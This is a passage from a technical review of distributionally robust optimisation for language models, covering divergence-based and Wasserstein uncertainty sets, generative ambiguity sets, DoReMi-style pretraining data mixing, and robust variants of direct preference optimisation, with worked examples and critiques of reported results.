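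This works because the list of words is known in advance. For whole sentences, the list would have to include every possible string, and the adversary would put as much probability as it could on the string with the highest loss, which is probably gibberish.

### What the direction of the KL divergence allows

Suppose 99% of q follows p and the other 1% is text that is impossible under p. Then KL(q‖p) is infinite, but KL(p‖q) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01, because q gives every piece of training text 0.99 times its probability under p. The table compares this shift with a subpopulation shift in which q is p restricted to a tenth of the data.

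| Distance between q and p | 1% new text | A tenth of the old text |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | infinite | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared, E_p[(r − 1)²] | infinite | 9 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.01 | infinite |
| Chi-squared with p and q exchanged | 0.01 | infinite |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences) | 0.01 | 0.9 |

All five are f-divergences. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), an f-divergence rules out new text if f(r) grows faster than linearly in r, as it does in the first two rows. So the limit applies to the CVaR, KL and chi-squared sets used for reweighting, but not to every f-divergence.

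Exchanging p and q gives KL(p‖q), which is infinite whenever q assigns zero probability to anything that has positive probability under p. An uncertainty set based on it therefore excludes any test set made up of a single group, the main case studied in most of this literature. If the training data are 90% news and 10% reviews, a test set of reviews alone is outside the uncertainty set at any finite radius. Even a test set with 1% news has a divergence of 3.82.

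A limit on KL(p‖q) means that q must still make the training data reasonably probable. An older review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), describes earlier work that used this direction of the KL divergence, under the name Burg entropy, to define the set of all distributions that give the observed data a certain likelihood. But the limit doesn't restrict what the new 1% consists of, which could be Turkish or random characters. Because the log loss has no upper bound, that 1% can make the worst-case loss arbitrarily large. Some other restriction has to keep the new text plausible.

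### Moving sentences at a cost

Wasserstein sets restrict new text by its distance from old text. The adversary may turn a training example x into any other example z at a cost c(x, z), as long as the average cost stays below the radius κ. With a price τ per unit of cost, the worst-case loss is

min over τ ≥ 0 of ( τκ + E_p[ max over z of (loss(z) − τ · c(x, z)) ] )

The exponential tilt reweights the training examples, whereas here each example keeps its weight and moves to wherever the loss minus τ times the distance moved is highest. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.2, a paraphrase at distance 1 has a loss of 0.9, and a jumble of words at distance 5 has a loss of 3. At τ = 1 the review doesn't move. At τ = 0.6 it moves to the paraphrase, which scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. At τ = 0.5 it moves to the jumble, which scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

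This approach also assumes that nearby texts are plausible and mean roughly the same thing. The number of changed words is a very poor measure of distance, because "the food was good" and "the food was bad" differ by one word and have opposite labels. Distances between the vectors that a network computes for sentences may work better, but the worst-case vector need not correspond to any sentence.

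The maximum over z is also hard to compute. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases in which Wasserstein DRO is known to be tractable: a finite grid of possible examples, certain simple losses and linear models, or a smooth loss with a radius small enough to make the inner problem concave. None of these cases covers a deep network with a maximum taken over all sentences.

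Their own Sinkhorn set adds a penalty on the entropy of the adversary's moves, with a strength ε. This replaces the maximum over z with

τε · log E_ν[ exp( (loss(z) − τ · c(x, z)) / (τε) ) ]

where ν is a distribution that the designer chooses. Each training example now spreads over many possible z instead of jumping to one. In the example with τ = 0.6 and all three texts equally likely under ν, ε = 0.1 leaves 15.8% on the original review and puts 83.6% on the paraphrase and 0.6% on the jumble. With ε = 1 the shares are 34.5%, 40.8% and 24.7%. As ε goes to zero, the result approaches the Wasserstein one, whose worst case for n training examples occupies at most n + 1 points.

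The Sinkhorn method replaces the search for a maximum with an average over samples, and Wang and colleagues prove that their training algorithm needs nearly as few samples as the best possible method. Its gradients are biased, for the same reason that a normaliser estimated on a mini-batch is. A version of the support condition also returns, because the worst case can contain only text that is possible under ν. Wang and colleagues also show that the Sinkhorn worst case never exceeds that of a KL set centred on a blurred version of p, in which each training example spreads over its neighbours, so the density ratio returns with this smoothed distribution in the denominator.

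For text, a language model could serve as ν, since it gives some probability to every string, but most of its samples would be far from a given training sentence. Adding Gaussian noise to a vector produces nearby points, but sampling nearby sentences would require a paraphrasing model, and its errors would become part of the uncertainty set.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on stock ordering, portfolio choice and adversarial classification. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) applies it to control systems. Neither work deals with language modelling.

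### Perturbing a generative model

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang fit a generative model to the training data and let the adversary change its parameters ψ, as long as the model can still reconstruct the training data well. Their method does not use a distance between examples. The predictor trains on the examples the adversary generates, whereas P-DRO uses its generative adversary only to weight real examples.

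The reconstruction loss J(ψ) is part of the ordinary training objective of diffusion models, which turn noise into data step by step, and of variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an example into a short vector and rebuild it. That objective is an upper bound on the model's average negative log-likelihood, which gives

KL(p‖q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C

R measures how well the model's starting noise matches what the encoding process produces, and C includes the unknown entropy of p. Neither depends on the parameters being changed, so a limit on J(ψ) also limits the divergence. But nobody can say at what value, because C is unknown. (Wen and Yang describe all f-divergence sets as confined to the support of p. This is too sweeping, since the KL direction they rely on is itself an f-divergence.)

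The method starts with a model fitted to the training data and then repeats the following steps:

1. Generate samples and compute the predictor's loss on each.
2. Update the generator to increase E_ψ[loss] − τ · J(ψ). A reinforcement-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, makes samples with a high loss more probable and clips large changes.
3. Raise τ if J(ψ) is above its limit, and lower it otherwise. Go back to step 1 several times.
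4. Generate a new dataset and train the predictor on it.

Wen and Yang prove that the adversary's average shortfall from the best permitted generator shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of inner rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact maximum for the current τ, which a few gradient steps on a neural network do not guarantee. If the generator can only come within a distance Γ of the real test distribution, a further error proportional to Γ remains.

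In their main experiment, they trained a small recurrent network to predict the carbon intensity of electricity. They trained it on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested it on 14 combinations of region and year from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors and training times.

| Method | Average error | Worst error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
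| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| P-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| Wasserstein DRO on a VAE's compressed vectors | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| Generative set, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |
| Generative set, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |

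The generative sets have the lowest errors by a clear margin. The VAE version nearly matches the average error of the diffusion version in about a quarter of the time. But adding generated data without an adversary gives 62% of the diffusion version's improvement over ordinary training.

It's also unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from reaching beyond the support of p. Wen and Yang report how far each test set is from the training data, but not whether its sequences had zero probability under p. KL DRO, which can't assign probability outside that support, still reduced the average error by 36%. A limit on J(ψ) of about 0.015 worked best on average, and the error rose with smaller or larger limits, so choosing the limit well requires some idea of which distribution shifts to expect.

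The second experiment trained a tiny classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits from MNIST and US mail (USPS), with and without added noise. Training with the generative set gave an average accuracy of 71.5%, against 67.1% for Wasserstein DRO, 65.3% for KL DRO and 62.0% for ordinary training. On clean MNIST digits, KL DRO was slightly better than the generative set, at 86.9% against 85.3%. The researchers also made small random shifts to the compressed vectors that produced the classifier's training images, so the gain may not be due entirely to the changed generator.

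Neither experiment used text, where the likelihood limit would be surprisingly loose. Suppose a language model has a perplexity of 50 on 20-token training sentences, and the limit allows the adversary a perplexity of 55. Each sentence's probability can then fall by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The adversary could keep only 15% of its probability on the old text and put the other 85% on any other text. The only obstacle would be the difficulty of moving a network's parameters that far.

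Generated text can also be garbled or mislabelled. If the predictor is a language model, training it on garbled text makes it produce more garbled text. A generator fitted to English reviews is also unlikely to produce correct Turkish however its parameters change, so even this set mostly covers variations on the generator's training data.

### Restaurant reviews and hotel reviews

Plain reweighting can help with new text if that text resembles something in the training data. Oren and colleagues trained language models on Yelp reviews and news, then tested them on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which they treat as similar to the training data but not strictly a subpopulation of it. Restaurant and hotel reviews both cover service, but hotel reviews contain more about rooms and locations and less about food. With ordinary training, performance on the hotel reviews worsened rapidly as the Yelp share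 of the training data fell from 70% to 10%. Topic CVaR avoided much of this decline. Its perplexity was about 4 points lower than ordinary training's on the hotel reviews and 5.5 points lower on Yelp.

The DRO guarantee doesn't cover this gain. The adversary raised the weight of review-like topics, which plausibly made the model better at reviews in general, including hotel reviews. A density ratio can't express this transfer because it excludes all text outside the training distribution's support, however similar that text is to the training data. Similarly, when news made up 30% of the training data, ordinary training did better on Yelp than it did with the same Yelp sentences alone, even though the added text came from outside the test distribution.

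Still, this result covers only one domain, which is close to the training data. The way the data was prepared also made the shift milder. Oren and colleagues replaced names of people and places with tags and built a shared vocabulary from the most frequent words of each corpus, so it probably included common hotel words. Yelp also lists hotels, so the training data may have contained some hotel reviews, which would make part of the test an ordinary subpopulation shift.

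The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that reweighting can help on new text when the topics it favours resemble that text. Evaluating on medical notes or another language would test whether topic CVaR is robust beyond subpopulation shifts. Reweighting could also do harm, since ordinary training remained better on common news sentences. If the new domain had been magazine articles, favouring reviews might well have raised the perplexity.

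## Reference models in choosing pretraining data

Unlike Oren and colleagues, who knew they would test on reviews, developers of general-purpose language models don't know what text users will give the model. They must still decide how much web text, code and Wikipedia to train it on. They used to set these shares, or domain weights, by intuition or by tuning them on a set of tasks. Tuning can take thousands of training runs and may overfit to the chosen tasks. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) proposed setting the weights by worst-group training instead.

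DoReMi combines the baselined loss from topic CVaR with Group DRO's update. DRO is normally used to train a robust model, but DoReMi discards that model and uses the adversary's weights as the training mixture for a much larger model.

### From two small models to a mixture

The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as the corpus's default proportions.
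2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with Group DRO. The adversary raises the weight of domains where the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training.
4. Draw a new training set in these proportions and train the large model on it as usual.

The adversary in step 2 uses the excess loss:

loss_θ(x) − loss_ref(x) = log( p_ref(x) / p_θ(x) )

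The excess loss on a token is the log of the ratio of the reference model's probability, p_ref, to the proxy model's, p_θ. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the proxy gives it 0.25, the excess loss is log 2, about 0.69. Its average over a domain with true distribution p_i is KL(p_i‖p_θ) − KL(p_i‖p_ref). The domain's entropy, which Oren and colleagues estimated with a bigram model, cancels in this difference and doesn't need to be estimated.

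DoReMi sets the excess loss to zero on every token where the proxy does better than the reference model. Xie and colleagues explain that Group DRO's optimiser requires a non-negative loss. The update would work with negative numbers, because adding a constant to every domain's loss leaves the normalised weights unchanged, but clipping changes them. If the excess is 0.5 on one token and −0.5 on the next, the two models have the same average loss, but the clipped average excess is 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens.

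Suppose three domains have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and excess losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With a step size of 1, which Xie and colleagues used throughout, the update multiplies the weights by e^0.1, e^0.2 and e^0.9. The products are 0.663, 0.366 and 0.246, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. (DoReMi then mixes in 0.1% of uniform weights, so that no domain disappears.)

In practice the excess losses are noisy. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can oscillate substantially when the model sees its data only once. Averaging the weights smooths out the oscillations, but if two domains alternate between 90:10 and 10:90, the average is 50:50, a mixture on which the proxy never trained. Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee for convex losses that covers the averaged weights together with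 the averaged model. It doesn't apply to DoReMi, which keeps only the averaged weights and trains a language model, whose loss isn't convex.

### What the weights take for granted

DoReMi assumes that the reference model's loss shows how low the loss on each domain can go. If the reference model learned one domain badly, that domain gets too little weight, just as unequal baseline errors distort the weights in topic CVaR.

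A better baseline would be the best loss achievable on each domain. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) defines excess loss relative to this baseline, for groups whose records contain different information. Finding that loss requires training a separate model for each domain. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trains one specialist model per task to mix data for preference training.

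The second assumption is that the text within each domain stays fixed, as in topic CVaR. Xie and colleagues define domains by the source of the text. They expect finer domains to give better results, but warn that the adversary could then put all its weight on a few bad examples. Finally, DoReMi assumes that weights found with a small model also suit a large one, although the large model may have more to gain on different domains.

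### When a fixed mixture can replace the game

Training the large model on a fixed mixture gives up the min-max game. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) worked out when this can still give the same solution. At a DRO solution, no small change to the parameters can lower the loss on every domain at once, because that would also lower the worst one. Some weighted average of the domains' gradients must therefore be zero, so the DRO solution is a stationary point of ordinary training on the mixture with those weights.

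If the loss is convex in the parameters, every stationary point is a minimum, so ERM on the right mixture solves the same problem, but if the loss is not convex, it may not. In Słowik and Bottou's counterexample, two domains have losses of tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny penalty on large w. The worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. But w = 0 is a local maximum of the average loss over an equal mixture, so training on that mixture moves w away from 0. At w = 3 the average loss is only about 0.02, while the larger loss is almost 1. Słowik and Bottou suspect this rarely happens in very large networks, but say they lack the evidence to be sure.

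They also prove a converse that is awkward for DoReMi. For any mixture, if a model is at a local minimum of the average loss and its own loss on each domain is used as the reference loss, then the model is also at a local minimum of the worst-case excess loss. This is because any change that lowered the worst excess would also lower the loss on every domain, and therefore the average loss. So a suitable choice of reference losses can justify any mixture. People who use DRO still have to decide how much each domain matters, but they make much of that decision when they choose the reference model.

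Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, avoid the convexity problem by assuming a model that can represent any bounded function. The best mixture is then the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest. For the usual log loss, finding this mixture is a concave problem with one maximum. MixMax trains a model on each group, combines the models' predictions using the current mixture weights, and adjusts the weights to increase the combined model's loss.

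For example, suppose the next word is always "good" or "bad", and is "good" 90% of the time in one domain and 30% in another. The hardest mixture to predict has one third of the first domain and two thirds of the second, because "good" then has a probability of one half. A model trained on this mixture has a loss of 0.69 in both domains, and no other prediction has a lower worst-case loss. MixMax uses this plain loss, not the excess over the lowest possible loss in each domain. The lowest possible losses are 0.33 and 0.61, so the model's excess loss is 0.37 in the first domain and 0.08 in the second. Equalising the excess losses would take a mixture with about 53% of the first domain.

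Thudi and Maddison tested language modelling only on a toy problem, with small transformers and sequences of up to ten tokens from three random processes. MixMax found better mixtures than DoReMi, Group DRO and equal weights, especially when the processes were very different. They scored the mixtures by worst-case plain loss, which may have disadvantaged DoReMi, since it minimises excess loss. On tables of income data and face annotations, MixMax raised the worst-group accuracy of boosted decision trees by up to 3.2 points over balanced data.

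### DoReMi's results in 2023

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a collection of 22 text domains, using a reference model and a proxy model with 280 million parameters each. They used the resulting domain weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The weight on general web text (Pile-CC) rose from 11% in The Pile's defaults to 61%, a density ratio of 5.4, while the weight on scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model trained on the new weights was on average 6.5 points more accurate on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than a model trained on the default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The table shows log-perplexity (the average log loss per token) across domains for the 8-billion-parameter model,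 trained with weights from proxies of different sizes.

| Size of proxy and reference model | Worst domain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

With the 280-million-parameter proxy model, the worst domain improved by 0.25 and the average by 0.24, so DoReMi made training more efficient across domains but helped neglected ones little more than the rest. Perplexity fell on all 22 domains, including ArXiv, whose weight DoReMi had cut by a factor of 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text need few examples, and that training on the text in between also helps the model predict other text.

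The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave worse weights than the 280-million one and favoured a different collection of web pages, although a larger proxy might be expected to give better weights by resembling the final model more closely. The larger proxy was also a poor model. Its worst-domain log-perplexity was 2.11, while an ordinary model of the same size reached 1.94, so Group DRO had failed to improve the worst-domain loss it was meant to minimise. Yet the proxy's weights still helped when Xie and colleagues trained a fresh 1-billion model on the new mixture, which reached 1.92. They suspect that weighting the gradients harmed the proxy, since the fresh model trained on resampled data instead. This fits the translation experiments, where resampling also worked better than weighting. But it also means that DoReMi's success is poor evidence for the min-max theory, because the proxy's training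 hadn't come close to solving the min-max problem that was supposed to produce the weights.

On the eight domains of the GLaM dataset, DoReMi's results depended on the reference model. When the reference model was trained on equally weighted domains, DoReMi's mixture was only about as good as equal weights. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model on that mixture and repeated the procedure. The share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%, the share of forums fell from 16% to 4%, and accuracy matched that of weights tuned on the test tasks. A third round changed almost nothing.

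### Against an equal mixture

The large gains on The Pile were over its default weights, which its creators had chosen by hand. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a simpler and stronger baseline, stratified sampling, which takes equally from every domain and needs no extra runs. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains. The table shows DoReMi's change in average test perplexity relative to stratified sampling, with negative numbers being improvements. In the last column, DoReMi learned its weights on short runs that together used at most half the training of a full run.

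| Training data | Full-length runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Books, StackExchange | −0.22 | −0.70 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | +5.30 | +1.82 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +6.90 | +1.16 |
| All seven domains | +0.70 | +2.34 |

DoReMi won three comparisons narrowly and lost three, two of them by a wide margin. All three losses were on mixtures that include code from GitHub, a domain whose weight DoReMi had also cut by more than half on The Pile. The length of the runs also affected the results, but in no consistent direction, so the weights can be hard to transfer even between models of the same size.

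None of the other three learned-mixture methods, nor a grid search over ten mixtures, beat stratified sampling on all six combinations. Chen and colleagues trace the failures to each method's implicit assumption about how the mixture affects the losses. They write this as

next loss on domain i = current loss − Σ_j A_ij · (weight of domain j)

where A_ij is how much training on domain j helps with domain i. When they fitted A to actual training runs, the formula predicted the losses well. In DoReMi, A_ij is zero unless i = j, so training on Wikipedia is supposed to help only with Wikipedia. This can't be right, given that ArXiv perplexity improved on The Pile after ArXiv had almost disappeared from the training data. Across DoReMi and two other methods, how closely the assumed values matched the fitted ones accounted for about half of the variation in results.

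The paper's own method, Aioli, estimates A and adjusts the mixture during training. It beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, but by only 0.27 points on average.

The test used at most about 0.7 billion training tokens, compared with about 100 billion for DoReMi. It also measured average perplexity, while DoReMi targets the worst domain. But Xie and colleagues' first round on GLaM showed no clear gain over equal weights either, even with an 8-billion-parameter model. So a good deal of DoReMi's gain on The Pile may be due to the dataset's default weights.

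Re-Mix adapts DoReMi to robotics, and its data weights reportedly beat both uniform and hand-chosen ones. But according to *ProMix* (2026), a successor that uses less compute, Re-Mix trained the reference and proxy models at nearly full size, roughly doubling the compute needed for training. Re-Mix claimed, without measuring it, that the weights would transfer to other model sizes, and never tested how much the reference model contributed.

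### Excess loss on single examples

A reference model can also help set the weights of individual examples. In *Model Steering*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply ordinary DRO to the excess loss of each example and call the method DRRho. With a CVaR limit, it trains on the examples with the highest excess loss. With a KL penalty, it weights each example by exp(excess loss/τ). DRRho keeps the weights close to uniform, which its theory requires, whereas DoReMi lets the domain weights move any distance from uniform.

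For a chi-squared limit of size ρ/n, where n is the number of training examples, they prove that with high probability

R(trained model) ≤ R(best model) + √( (2ρ/n) · Var[loss_best − loss_ref] ) + C/n

where R is the expected loss under p and C grows with ρ and the range of the losses. Ordinary DRO has a similar bound, but with the variance of the best model's loss itself. Suppose the best model has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four equally common kinds of text, and the reference model has 1.2, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.2. The variance is 1.25 for the losses and 0.005 for the differences, so subtracting the reference loss makes the square-root term about 16 times smaller. A reference model that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, as with the baseline in topic CVaR.

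Wei and colleagues also prove that the trained model is at most C/n worse than the reference model, provided the reference model belongs to the same class. They conclude that if the reference model was trained on m examples by ERM, about √m examples are enough to match it, ignoring constants. A thousand examples would then match a reference model trained on a million. But the constants are large, because the theorem requires ρ to grow with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. For a VC dimension of 1,000, C/n alone is larger than the whole range of the loss until n reaches about five million, so the bound guarantees nothing for a large network at realistic data sizes. The bound also applies only to the average loss under p, so it never protects against a shift in the data.

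All the experiments used CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, so none of them shows that DRRho works for language models. In CLIP training, each image has one correct caption, and DRRho sets how much weight the wrong captions get. Wei and colleagues trained on 192 million image-caption pairs and measured how often the model correctly named the object in an ImageNet photograph without having trained on that task.

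| Reference model | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.37% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, small version | 63.32% | 68.84% |
| Medium-sized model trained on 2 billion pairs | 76.23% | 69.19% |
| Large model trained on 2 billion pairs | 81.41% | 68.69% |

The new model scored 5.5 points higher than the weakest reference model, but using much stronger reference models made almost no difference. If a strong model is available, training the new model to imitate it works about as well (69.15% with the medium-sized reference model). The gain in data efficiency is more useful. On smaller datasets, DRRho with OpenAI's model as the reference needed half the data to match training without a reference model.

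The measured effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size does not match the four-text example. Subtracting the reference loss reduced the variance by about 40%, which would make the square-root term a little over 20% smaller.

### Data mixing in 2026

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) defines the goal as finding the mixture whose trained model has the lowest validation loss, without any worst case. Solving this exactly would mean training a model for every candidate mixture, so most methods approximate it. According to *LinMix* (2026), popular methods now train many small models on random mixtures and fit a regression that predicts performance from the domain weights.

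Regression needs many more small runs than the two DoReMi uses, but it directly measures how one domain affects performance on another, which DoReMi's update doesn't account for. Regression also needs a target to predict, which can include code and mathematics if the developer cares about them. DoReMi was designed for developers who didn't want to choose a target.

*LinMix* argues that random mixtures are often too similar to separate the effects of hundreds of domains, so its small runs either leave a domain out or include it at its maximum share. On models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, this gave relative gains of up to 46% on a programming benchmark and 14% on school mathematics, compared with regression on random mixtures.

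Fixed mixtures are still used even when the method for finding them adapts during training. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) updates the domain weights step by step to bring a model closer to a chosen target model, then combines the weights from these steps into a single mixture for a second training run, much as DoReMi does.

Researchers still use worst-group weights for other kinds of training. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies them when one model learns from several teachers. Because noisy losses can distort the adversary's weights, it uses robust statistics such as the median of several group averages, which a few extreme examples can't change much.

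## Density ratios in preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on people's judgements of its answers. Each example consists of a prompt x, an answer y_w that a rater preferred, and an answer y_l that the rater rejected. The raters are only a sample of the model's future users, and other users may prefer different answers. Several research groups have therefore applied DRO to this stage.

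Most of their methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model is a policy π, a distribution over answers to each prompt. It should earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy π_ref:

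maximise E_π[reward] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

This has the same form as the penalised problem behind the exponential tilt, with the reward in place of the loss and β in place of τ. The best policy is therefore π_ref · exp(reward/β)/Z, where Z depends only on the prompt, and solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers y_w to σ(reward of y_w − reward of y_l), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Z cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

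loss = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The number inside σ is the pair's margin. Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.3 when the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, by a factor of about 36,000. Making each token of a 110-token preferred answer just 10% more probable is enough to produce this factor if the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

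### One ratio inside the loss, another outside

DPO already contains a density ratio, and DRO adds another.

| | Policy ratio, π_θ/π_ref | Pair ratio, q/p |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Two models' probabilities for the same answer | Two distributions' probabilities for a whole preference pair |
| Where it enters | Inside the loss on the pair | As a weight on that loss |
| What changes it | Training the policy | The adversary |
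| What limits it | β | The radius κ or the temperature τ |

The policy ratio in DPO resembles P-DRO's q_ψ/q_ψ0, but DPO's penalty is defined relative to the frozen model itself, not an unknown density that the model stands in for, so DPO doesn't need the fixed-ratio assumption.

The policy ratio changes what a high loss means. A DPO loss above 0.69 means that the policy has moved in the wrong direction on a pair since training began, but the loss does not measure how badly the policy ranks the two answers in absolute terms. Even if the reference policy strongly favours an answer that some raters dislike, those raters' pairs start at a loss of 0.69, like all the others.

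### KLDPO and WDPO

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) put an uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and raters' choices. Their KLDPO method defines the set by KL divergence, and their WDPO method defines it by Wasserstein distance. Neither needs group labels.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a short answer to some prompt and 20% prefer a long one. With enough data, DPO gives this pair a margin of log 4, about 1.39, in favour of the short answer. A 50:50 split has a KL divergence of about 0.22 from the original. If the uncertainty set allows that split, the best robust margin is 0, so training favours neither answer and the policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. The adversary can produce that split only if some pairs in the sample record a preference for the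 long answer.

KLDPO weights each pair by

w_i ∝ exp( (loss_i − average loss)/τ )

Normalising the weights cancels the average, so this is the ordinary exponential tilt. The published temperatures are very low, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, half of P-DRO's starting value, KLDPO trains almost entirely on the highest-loss pair in whatever set it normalises over, unless the code rescales the losses.

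WDPO replaces its adversary with a penalty:

average DPO loss + ρ₀ · √(average of ‖∇_z loss‖²)

Here ∇_z is the gradient with respect to the example z, so the penalty is large when small changes to an example would change its loss a lot. Earlier theory shows that training with this penalty is nearly equivalent to Wasserstein DRO for small radii and large samples. But text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to the vectors that represent the text.

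For both methods, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would improve the rate. The proofs assume that

- the policy is log-linear, with fixed features and one layer of adjustable parameters of bounded size,
- raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model,
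- the differences between the two answers' features vary in every direction under every distribution in the uncertainty set, and
- training solves the min-max problem exactly.

The third condition becomes harder to meet as the uncertainty set grows, because a large set includes distributions concentrated on a few similar pairs. The last condition excludes the approximate algorithms that Xu and colleagues run.

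The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, ten features, parameters of length at most 1, and the best possible variation in the features, the WDPO bound on the squared error at 95% confidence doesn't drop below 4 until n reaches about 1.7 million. The squared distance between any two permitted parameter vectors is at most 4, so the bound gives no information at smaller n. The KLDPO bound contains a further exponential factor.

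### What the KLDPO experiments measured

All three experiments in the main text use reward models to simulate raters. In the first, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, then tested on preferences that shifted step by step towards angry text. As expected from DRO, DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust methods stayed stable.

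The second experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 criteria. Xu and colleagues trained on three different pairs of criteria and tested on five scores. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five scores for every training pair. One pair, correctness and helpfulness, was also among the test scores, so the robust methods beat DPO even where nothing had shifted. They may have trained the model more effectively, since robustness doesn't explain an advantage without a shift.

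For the third, the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, and the trained models were tested on six public benchmarks. The table shows the scores on four of them as fractions of the maximum.

| Model and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO, stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
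| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains in following instructions are large at every model size, but multi-step reasoning fell by 8 points at 8 billion parameters. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model is worse at mathematics than the two smaller ones, which suggests that DPO damaged it. The table has no scores from before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics or may only have done less harm. The table also doesn't report variation between runs, and its benchmarks test skills rather than the preferences of a different population.

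Other work changes the set or the training method. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, target shifts in the prompts and build robust versions of both reward-based RLHF and DPO. When trained on one preference dataset and tested on two others, their robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on some tasks, such as reasoning. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines DRO with REBEL, which trains a policy by regression on differences in reward.

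### Dr. DPO tilts the other way

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, interpret DPO itself as a form of DRO. The KL penalty keeps the policy within some radius η of π_ref, and they derive β = √(V / (2η)), where V is the variance of the reward under π_ref. A poor reference policy calls for a larger radius and so a smaller β. In their experiments, the best β fell as they added low-quality text to the reference policy's training data. The mathematics is the same as in DRO, but there is no adversary, because the distribution that moves away from π_ref is the policy being trained, and it moves towards high reward.

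The same thing happens in their new method, Dr. DPO, which reweights the pairs. Its objective is

max over q of E_q[h], with KL(q‖p) limited, where h = log σ(margin)

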